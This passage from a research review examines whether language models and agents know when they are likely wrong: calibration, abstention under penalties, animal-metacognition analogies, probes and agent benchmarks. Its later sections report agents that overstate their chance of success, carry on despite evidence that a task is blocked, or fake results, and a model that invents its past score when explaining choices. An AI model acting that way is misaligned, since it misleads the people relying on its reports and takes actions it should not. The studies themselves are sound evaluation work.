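| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

Applying the threshold raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Wang, Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have useful confidence but don't use it. However, all ten models still scored below 0, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

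Overconfident models can lose points even when a threshold blocks their less confident answers. When λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 10, the answers that pass the threshold have to be right at least 91% of the time to break even. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 20 of 100 answers and only 8 of those are right. All 20 pass the threshold, so the model scores 8 − 10 × 12 = −112. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' expected calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so this must have happened often. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 mainly because its average stated confidence was only 51%, so the threshold blocked nearly all its answers. Most of the improvement on this exam came from answering less, which doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong.

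The GPQA results are better evidence for the claim because GPT-5-nano's confidence there was roughly accurate. It averaged 68%, with a calibration error of only 0.09. With a penalty of 10 or more, the model should have abstained on almost every question, but its decisions matched the rule 0.5% of the time, which means it answered nearly everything.

Applying the threshold can lower a model's score on easy questions. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was right almost every time, but its average confidence was only 81%, so the threshold withheld many right answers and slightly reduced its score.

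The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, because it told them to "provide your best answer" and state a confidence level, and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried a second version that told models to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference, which suggests that the models had not merely misunderstood the first version. But the second version also asked for the model's best answer, so the conflict between that request and the option to abstain remained.

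### Warnings about a risky answer

Servajean and Servajean tested whether models act cautiously when they cannot abstain. They used the same three two-choice tasks as in their experiments on meta-d′, but some prompts warned that one answer carried a high risk. A cautious model should then give that answer only when the evidence for it is strong, which moves the criterion, c.

GPT-5 did this on all three tasks. Its criterion was below −0.6 when the warning was about one answer and above 0.6 when it was about the other.

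DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 usually moved in the right direction too. Servajean and Servajean compared every pair of prompts for each model and task, making 27 comparisons in all. Of the differences, 22 were clear, three were statistically significant but possibly too small to matter, and two were not statistically significant.

A model could shift its criterion without using its uncertainty, by avoiding the risky answer at random, but this would lower its d′. If an observer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 switched 35% of its "positive" answers to "negative" at random, its criterion would move to about 0.6 and its d′ would fall to 1.4. If it switched only the positive answers with the weakest evidence, its d′ would stay at 2. In the experiment, d′ differed clearly in only 4 of the 27 comparisons, so in most cases the models seem to have used their uncertainty, switching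 the answers they had least evidence for.

The exceptions include some of GPT-5's results. On the missing-word task, one of the warnings changed its d′ by 41%, so the warning affected both how well it did the task and how cautious it was. Servajean and Servajean repeated the analysis with the criterion divided by d′ and reached the same conclusions.

The experiment can't show whether the models became cautious by the right amount, because the warnings didn't quantify how bad a mistake would be. It also didn't record confidence in the same trials, so the models may have relied on evidence that their confidence ratings don't reflect.

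### Why do the experiments disagree?

Differences between models are unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-5 reacted strongly to warnings, while the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano ignored numerical penalties. GPT-4o offers a better comparison because two studies tested it. It abstained on more than half of the questions in Kumaran and colleagues' second phase, but when *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested it with numerical rewards and penalties, it behaved much more like the models in RiskEval.

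Wu and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google multiple-choice questions on medicine (MedQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In one condition, a wrong answer lost 1 point and a right one earned nothing, so refusing was always at least as good as answering. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When Wu and colleagues removed the questions and asked the models whether to take a gamble with the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could recognize a bad bet when it was presented alone, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a difficult question.

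To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues separated the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate confidence, and decide whether to submit the answer. In one version the model did all three in a single reply. In another, called prompt chaining, each step was a separate prompt that included the results of the earlier ones. These are the average scores of the six models when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8:

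| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of scoring | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Scoring stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one reply | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the scoring rule hardly helped. It raised GPT-4o's GPQA score only from −3.34 to −3.21. Separate prompts raised that score to −0.05 and also helped the other five models. As in RiskEval, though, the average GPQA score remained well below the 0 a model would get by refusing every question. Separate prompts also lowered average scores slightly when the penalty for mistakes was small, because the models then refused questions they should have answered.

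Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the incentive matters a great deal. Here are the five set-ups side by side:

| Experiment | What the prompt says about risk | How the model can be cautious | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, second phase | A question may have no right answer, and it is better to be safe | Choose option 5 | Models abstained on 27% to 82% of questions |
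| Kumaran and colleagues, fourth phase | Answer only if more than T% confident | Choose option 5 to ask an oracle | Abstention rose with T, but not by the right amount |
| RiskEval | A wrong answer loses λ points | Write "ABSTAIN" | The penalty made almost no difference |
| Wu and colleagues | A wrong answer loses a stated number of points | Choose the letter N | The penalty made little difference without separate prompts |
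| Servajean and Servajean | One of the two answers is high-risk | Give the other answer | The criterion moved in most comparisons |

Models became more cautious when given direct instructions about what to be careful about or how confident to be before answering. They mostly failed when they had to convert points into a confidence threshold and compare their confidence with it. Arithmetic alone can't explain these failures, because the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment could evaluate the gamble in isolation, and the models in RiskEval also didn't follow the plain instruction to abstain if they weren't confident enough.

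Other studies suggest that wording can matter more than the size of the penalty. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Kim and Jung (2026) found that an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the penalty, and Zong and colleagues (2026) found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions also increased abstention.

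The answer format is another possible reason. Kumaran and colleagues made the models reply with a single digit, so the models chose between abstaining and the four answers in one step. In RiskEval, the models wrote an answer in their own words and then stated their confidence, by which time they had usually committed to an answer. The order can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues put the decision last in their single-reply version and it didn't help.

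The difficulty of the questions also matters. RiskEval's largest losses came from Humanity's Last Exam, where stated confidence is a very poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Servajean and Servajean used much easier tasks, and their models' confidence carried most of the information that an ideal observer's confidence would have carried.

No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations by giving one model the same questions with each kind of incentive. Servajean and Servajean propose part of such a test, which would add different levels of risk to multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain.

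### Monitoring without control

In Nelson and Narens's framework, a system can have information about its own errors without acting on it. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, a proposal for evaluating AI agents, that LLMs showed this pattern on the MIRROR benchmark. Wang (not the Wang of RiskEval) found that showing models their own scores did not significantly change how often they failed in their weak subjects, but having a separate program enforce limits cut the failure rate from 60% to 14%.

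MIRROR also had an intermediate condition, in which the models saw their scores with an instruction on how to use them. This reduced failures to 51%, a statistically significant drop, so Wang's statement that "only architectural constraint is effective" is too strong. The models responded somewhat to being told what to do, as they did in the other experiments.

The enforced limits are also less impressive when measured by work done correctly. The 14% failure rate assumes that whoever takes over a task always gets it right, but in a check of 540 of these handovers, the answers were right only about half the time. At that accuracy, the share of tasks that the whole system got right would rise from 37% to 48%. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary, because the model would have succeeded by itself.

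Another of Wang's comparisons raises doubts about the monitoring half of the diagnosis. Handing over every part in a weak subject, which was 48% of all parts on average, removes these failures by definition. Handing over the same number of parts, chosen by the model's confidence in each one, left a failure rate of about 32%. Choosing them at random would cut a 60% failure rate to about 31%, so the models' confidence in individual parts seems to have been useless for deciding which ones to hand over. A model's confidence can reflect its weakness in geometry without predicting which geometry problems it will get wrong, and better control would then have little useful information to act on.

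The strongest evidence for monitoring without control comes from single experiments showing that a model's confidence was good and that the model ignored it. GPT-5-nano's GPQA results are a fairly good example. GPT-4o's abstentions in Kumaran and colleagues' second phase are a milder one, because the model used its confidence but got less than a third of the available benefit. MIRROR and RiskEval's results on Humanity's Last Exam are not examples, because the confidence in both was too poor for the models to gain much by following it.

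These findings may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in RiskEval, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025, and the other experiments used older models. Newer models can decline to answer. The previous section's figures imply that Gemini 4 Argon leaves nearly a third of the Omniscience questions unanswered or only partly answered. But Omniscience uses a single fixed penalty for mistakes, so its results can't show whether Argon would answer more if the penalty were smaller.

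## Is the model reading its own state or judging how hard the question looks?

A model may decline the right questions without using any information about its own state. Most people and most LLMs get questions about obscure chess tournaments wrong, so a model could learn to decline all of them and do well. It would then also decline a question about the one tournament whose winner it could have named. Kumaran and colleagues partly allowed for this by controlling for the difficulty of each question. Psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when they began to ask whether animals know that they are uncertain.

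### The dolphin and the third paddle

In the first of these experiments, from 1995, a bottlenosed dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if it was at 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. Mistakes usually led to a timeout instead of food. A third paddle let the dolphin swap the tone for an easy one. As Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) recount in *Animal Metacognition*, the dolphin used this paddle most for tones about 14 Hz below 2,100 Hz, close to the smallest difference it could detect. It rushed to the paddles on easy trials and hesitated on hard ones.

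This looks like uncertainty, but the pitch of the tone also showed how hard each trial was. The dolphin could have learned that tones just under 2,100 Hz often led to timeouts and avoided those tones as it would anything unpleasant. Later experiments, mostly with rhesus monkeys, tried to rule out this explanation and several others.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The animal avoids particular stimuli | Make the answer depend on a relation between two stimuli, or on memory |
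| Past penalties taught it which trials to avoid | Delay the feedback and shuffle its order |
| Opting out is rewarding in itself | Let opting out lead only to another random trial |
| It notices its own hesitation, or opts out because no other response comes quickly | Make it choose before it sees the test |

For the first control, monkeys judged whether two boxes of dots were equally dense. The same box could appear in easy and hard pairs, so no single stimulus signalled difficulty, and the monkeys still opted out of the close comparisons. For the second, two monkeys got no rewards or timeouts until the end of each block of trials, when all the rewards came before the timeouts. One of the two still opted out sensibly. It declined two kinds of trial equally often, although it got 95% of one kind right and only 24% of the other. Both kinds were about equally far from the density at which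 it switched its answer from "sparse" to "dense". A monkey that avoided the kinds of trial it most often got wrong would have declined the second kind far more often.

The last control comes from Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test or decline it for a smaller but certain reward. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the ones they were forced to take. A monkey that declined at random would do equally well on both. (By the same test, GPT-4o's abstentions in the previous section were slightly better than random.) *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2025) reports that monkeys also decline more often when there was no picture to remember. This is strong evidence that they are reading their own state, because the experimenter has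 removed the memory directly and the monkey has to detect that it is missing.

*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009), a review of this work, distinguishes private mechanisms from public ones. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you use a private mechanism, because only you can search your memory. Whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology can be judged from public information, so a friend can judge it about as well as you can. Hampton thought at the time that public information might explain most or all of the animal results, but later concluded that some monkey metacognition does appear to rest on introspection (Hampton, 2019).

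Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept that monkeys do more than react to learned cues but still object to the word "metacognition". They think a monkey facing a hard choice foresees a likely timeout and picks the option that looks less risky. To do this, the monkey has to estimate risk but doesn't have to think about its own mind. Capuchin monkeys fit this account quite well. They hardly ever opted out when a guess had a 50% chance of success, which Smith and colleagues interpreted as a lack of uncertainty monitoring. But they began to opt out when a later task cut that chance to below 20%.

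Carruthers and Williams also cite a study by Nicholson and colleagues in which people did both an opt-out task like the monkeys' and a task in which they reported their confidence. Their performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated, which is a good reason not to treat skill at opting out as a substitute for accurate confidence reports, in people or in machines. The result doesn't show where the estimate of risk comes from. A monkey that judges a test risky because its memory is weak is using private information in Hampton's sense, whether or not it has any thought about its memory.

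In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave AI systems a test like the dolphin's. The systems were reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each had to tell apart two stimuli of varying similarity. It was rewarded for success and punished for failure, and it could decline to choose. The researchers report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their uncertainty. The objection to the dolphin experiment applies here too, since a system that has learned to avoid very similar stimuli would also opt out more as similarity rises.

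### The Delegate Game

Ackerman designed the Delegate Game to make such cues less useful. Each model first took a baseline test. In the game, the prompt showed the model 50 earlier questions, its own answers to them, and marks for a teammate's answers. The model then answered each new question or delegated it to the teammate. The questions came from GPQA and SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

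If a model uses its own confidence, it should delegate the questions that it got wrong on the baseline test. But it could also do this by recognising hard questions, so Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that other measured factors explain. The factors included the question's topic, its length, the type of answer, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for GPQA, how hard people had rated the question. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what share of college-educated people would get the question right, and controlled for its answer.

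Many of the 17 models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, and this tendency was generally stronger in newer models. But the highest partial correlation on any question set was 0.3. If we ignore the controls, a model that gets half the questions right and delegates half would, at a correlation of 0.3, keep 65% of the questions it can answer and 35% of those it can't. If its teammate also gets half of everything right, the team scores 57.5%, compared with 50% for either alone and 75% with perfect delegation.

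Whether a model answered a question correctly earlier is a rough measure of its confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore ran a second analysis using the entropy of the model's answer probabilities on the baseline test, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several options. This analysis measures how well the model used its confidence signal, whether or not that signal was accurate. The partial correlation between low entropy and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

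Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above that of the better of the two players, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below the better player.

Ackerman offers several reasons. Some models strongly preferred answering to delegating, even when their teammate had a perfect record. The four OpenAI models leaned significantly towards answering in all but one of their tests, which Ackerman attributes to post-training. When models kept a question, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence during the game may also differ from the confidence Ackerman had measured. Some models may also be unable to use the signal. When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices, it sometimes invented its past score and sometimes contradicted its own reasoning.

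The models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked, and they often misjudged its difficulty. Surface cues frequently predicted delegation at least as well as confidence did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them.

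In one variant of the game, the model wrote only its decision and saw the question again if it chose to answer. This addresses the last row of the table above, since the possible answers no longer compete directly with the option to delegate. The correlations shrank but generally remained. A second variant replaced the teammate with an option to pass, and the model gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Decisions in this variant followed apparent difficulty more closely than decisions in the Delegate Game. The models' stated confidence did too, which suggests that asking a model how sure it is may largely measure how hard the question looks.

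### The Second Chance Game

A model can infer from a question's difficulty that it probably got the question wrong, but not which answer it gave. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the prompt repeats a baseline question, states that the model's earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

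Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which said only that the response had been "lost in transmission". The score is the increase in the rate of changed answers from the neutral version to the game, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 30/80, or 0.38. Most models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

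A model could also raise its rate of change without anticipating its answer. Ackerman tested three such strategies on 12 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models.

| Rival strategy | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Chance accuracy on questions the model first got wrong | All models with a raised rate of change beat chance |
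| Choose an implausible option | No preference for the model's original second choice | Most models preferred their second choice, but a few, including Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, did not |
| Add random noise | More entropy than on the baseline test | Entropy rose for several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3 |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every test on both question sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning passed every test only on GPQA. The models that failed the entropy test may also have some ability to anticipate their answers, because their entropy may have risen when the unusual prompt confused them, not because they were adding noise.

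These tests don't rule out another strategy. A model could avoid whichever answer looks most tempting to any reader. That will often be the answer it gave, so it would beat chance and pick its second choice without knowing anything specific to itself. Researchers could test this by having a different model play the game on its behalf.

### Comparing the model with an outside predictor

The same idea gives the strongest control for surface difficulty. Statistical controls remove only the cues that a researcher has thought to measure, but a capable outside predictor can pick up cues that nobody has listed. If a model has private information about its errors, its own confidence signal should predict them better than another model's can from the same question:

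$$\text{self-advantage}=\mathrm{AUROC2}_{\text{self}}-\mathrm{AUROC2}_{\text{outside}}$$

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that models had essentially no advantage in predicting their own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of them would answer MMLU questions correctly. When the predictors saw only the question, Qwen predicted Llama's results about as well as Llama did, with an accuracy of 78.2% against 77.6%. This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting "right" would have done just as well. However, Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and without any training.

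Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Masked by Consensus*, because they measured AUROC2 instead of accuracy. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target model's activations from just after it had processed the question, and others used activations from a different model of similar size at the same point. Across three open models and five sets of questions, the target's own activations gave little or no consistent advantage.

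Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage for probes trained on the target model's own activations. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on the other model could do well by detecting whether that model knew the answer. On questions where only one model was right, probes on the target's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. They still had no advantage in maths. The paper's explanation is that factual questions depend on what a particular model has memorised, while a maths problem is hard for similar reasons whichever model attempts it.

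The 5% figure probably overstates the difference on ordinary questions. The outside probes learned from data on which the models usually agreed, so any sign in the activations that the model they read knew the answer usually meant the other model knew it too. That sign became misleading when the models disagreed. But it could mislead only if activations hold information specific to one model, so the factual result is still evidence of private knowledge.

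*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) looked for private knowledge within a single model. It compared a signal that detects errors after the model has answered with one that predicts from the question whether the model knows the answer. The two signals' directions in the network were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. Two random directions in a network with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, so this does not prove, as the paper claims, that the error signal is not a proxy for difficulty. The model's activations still predicted which errors it could correct when the analysis controlled for its knowledge, which is more convincing evidence.

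A probe's success shows that the information exists in the model, but the model may not be able to use it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites a case where a classifier reading a model's activations separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.85, while the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true scored 0.74. A possible reason is that models can report or control only a small share of their internal activity, as Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They showed models examples of their own activity along particular directions in the network, labelled with its strength, and then tested whether the models could report or control it.

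Outside predictors also do well on behaviour other than errors. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, given a record of their past behaviour. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached 0.28. Claude might be better at prediction in general, but the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's. Ashuach and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Binder and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, though mostly in simple settings.

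### What training on past accuracy teaches

If models have little self-knowledge, developers can try to train it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from such training in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained ten fairly small open models to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions, the probability they would assign to the correct option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and each test used categories absent from training.

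The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test questions was 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence and 0.73 for a probe after training. (Part of this gain may come from replacing a written number with a probe.) Yax and colleagues then asked whether the probe was really tracking accuracy or something they call output consistency:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88, whether that option is right or wrong. Its accuracy on that question is 97% in one case and 1% in the other.

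On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high for many questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong answer, and it never fell below 25%, the level of a blind guess. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic categories were very similar, while the medical test covered new topics such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on medicine or academic subjects, the models' confidence also switched to tracking consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

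Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking first-person metacognition because it relies on how concentrated the model's own beliefs are. They call accuracy tracking third-person because it resembles how an observer learns from experience which topics someone is good at. To check that the probe wasn't merely copying the output probabilities at the end of the network, they moved it to the middle. It still tracked consistency, but its advantage in tracking accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

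The monkey with delayed feedback showed a similar pattern. It often opted out because a trial was close to its own dividing line between "sparse" and "dense", and rarely because it usually got that trial wrong. A system that reads its own state in this way detects when it is undecided, which is not the same as when it is wrong.

The outside-predictor test is still needed to justify the label "first-person". The same questions tend to be easy for different models, so a second model might predict the first one's consistency just as well from the question alone. The models tested were also small and answered without written reasoning, and larger ones may learn something different.

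### Does the source of a good signal matter?

Someone who wants a chatbot to make fewer mistakes may not care whether its confidence comes from introspection. Xiao and colleagues make a strong case that, for this purpose, a good record of past answers is more useful than whatever private knowledge the model has. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. At a 5% error rate, its confidence scores allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own probabilities did. It also worked on models that were absent from its training.

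The usual reply is that learned cues fail when the questions change, which is why Hampton recommends testing animals with new stimuli. The accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues observed did fail when the questions changed. Xiao and colleagues found that their predictor transferred less well to new sets of questions than to new models, but it still ranked answers to the new questions better than a predictor trained on those questions. After recalibration on 5% of the new data, it also matched that predictor's calibration error and accuracy. Such a predictor may be good enough for a company that can keep collecting marked answers, but it is riskier for a system that faces unfamiliar questions and gets no feedback on its answers.

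Reading the model's own state has a different weakness, because a firmly held false belief can produce the same internal state as a true one. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model answered falsely because it had retrieved incorrect knowledge, its internal states were indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. Another model can sometimes catch these errors because it has learned different facts, but not when it holds the same false belief. When Xiao and colleagues showed their predictors Llama's answers as well as the questions, Qwen judged those answers more accurately than Llama did, which they attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

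## Do the tests hold for agents and for models trained to pass them?

Most of the experiments so far scored single answers from models not trained for the test. Developers increasingly use LLMs as agents, which take many steps to complete a task, using tools such as a code editor or a booking system. Developers can also train a model to abstain or to state its confidence more accurately. Both agent use and this kind of training make the measures harder to interpret.

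### What changes over many steps

An agent's confidence can be calibrated at each step and still mislead users about whether it will complete the task. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent and permanent, an agent that states 98% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated but will finish the task correctly only 36% of the time. In practice, agents repair some mistakes and build on others, so multiplying the steps' probabilities doesn't reliably estimate the chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trains agents to state their confidence that the whole run will succeed.

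Coverage and selective risk carry over to agents if the whole run is the unit. Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent completes without handing them over, and selective risk is the share of those completed tasks that it gets wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when companies can deploy agents, uses risk-coverage curves for whole workflows. However, repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts at each of 20 tasks are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 200. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling tasks, not attempts.

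The timing of an abstention also matters for agents. A chatbot that says "I don't know" has changed nothing, but an agent may cancel a flight before it finds no other seat and stops. An evaluator who reads only the final message could count this as a sensible abstention.

Agents can also ask for help. Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ, and asking the user costs k points but guarantees success. Asking earns 1 − k, while going ahead with probability p of success earns 1 − (1 + λ)(1 − p) on average. Asking is therefore better when

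$$p < 1-\frac{k}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ at 4 and k at 0.5, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% confident. At 85%, it should ask if it can, but go ahead if its only alternative is to stop.

### Agents overestimate their chance of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, or after seeing the finished code. In another version, the second agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

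| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC2 before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC2 after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC2 after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is large and consistent. The AUROC2s are all low, but with 100 tasks, each is uncertain by about ±0.12. The apparent advantage of judging before the work may therefore be due to chance. The judging agents also couldn't run code, and an agent that can test its own work may judge more accurately whether it succeeded.

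These estimates would help little in deciding which work to accept. If GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for successes and failures formed two bell curves of equal width, accepting only the half of its finished work with the highest estimates would lower selective risk from 65% to about 60%.

Confidence changed as evidence came in, as it should, but not in a useful way. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Its expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC2 fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Kaddour and colleagues describe a weak relationship between Claude's falling confidence and the outcome as a partial exception to the general lack of signal. However, the relationship is the reverse of what it should be, since confidence fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

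Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), so it became less confident overall but hardly better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failures, which would be a gain in sensitivity, but neither difference was statistically significant.

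### Do agents stop when a task is blocked?

Other studies give agents tasks that they shouldn't complete. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) altered web-shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks so that some became impossible, for example because the item to buy didn't exist. They measured whether agents stopped and how quickly.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. An agent passes only if it acts on the first task and refuses or asks a question on the second, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. The evaluators check the agent's actions as well as its final message.

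The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly more often (90.5% against 76.5%), while Claude abstained correctly more often (79.0% against 65.4%). Liu and colleagues measured how well each agent distinguished blocked tasks from sound ones (d′) separately from how cautious it was (c). They counted an abstention on a blocked task as a hit and one on a sound task as a false alarm, so a positive c means the agent leans towards acting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar d′ values (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 leaned more towards acting (c of 0.47 against 0.01).

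They then added instructions to be careful. Under the mild version, the agent was allowed to ask or decline if something was unclear. Under the strict version, it had to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and not proceed if any check failed.

| Model | Instruction | d′ | c | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 1.49 | 0.85 | 40% |
| | Mild | 1.72 | 0.42 | 56% |
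| | Strict | 1.90 | 0.24 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 1.32 | 0.76 | 37% |
| | Mild | 1.35 | 0.38 | 48% |
| | Strict | 1.80 | 0.40 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.73 | 0.01 | 59% |
| | Mild | 1.79 | −0.34 | 56% |
| | Strict | 1.77 | −0.65 | 51% |

The instructions only moved Claude's criterion, and because Claude was already cautious, it passed fewer pairs. The mild instruction also mostly moved DeepSeek's criterion, but this helped because DeepSeek had been too eager to act. The strict instruction also raised DeepSeek's d′, but Liu and colleagues wrote it with the benchmark's categories in mind, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of problem.

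In some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the evidence had appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on anyway. Liu and colleagues call this mostly a failure of compliance, not awareness, which seems too strong because an agent can receive evidence without understanding it. In one task, location records put a pedestrian in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models Liu and colleagues examined noticed that this was impossible.

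Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, scored whether an agent recognised an obstacle separately from how it responded. They gave GPT-5.5 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and made some of them impossible, for example by asking it to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks (84.4%), but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided faking a result in only 26 (40.6%). This is better evidence of monitoring without control, although a few of the failures may have come from stating the reason badly.

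Much like questions with no answer, both benchmarks test whether an agent notices that a task is impossible for anyone. Kaddour and colleagues' test instead measures whether an agent can predict its own failure on a task that is possible.

### Does the decision survive a second look?

Chen and colleagues also asked the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgments about whether a task was possible and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones. On the command-line tasks, 87% of its abstentions still counted as correct after the request, but none of the runs in which it had failed to abstain ended in a correct abstention. Scoring on these tasks was stricter after the request, so the agent may have given the wrong reason from the start in some of the 13% of abstentions that no longer counted as correct.

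The shop result suggests that a second look can help, partly because the agent could gather more evidence before deciding again. But a polite request is an easy test, and it doesn't show whether the agent would keep to a correct refusal if a user kept insisting.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

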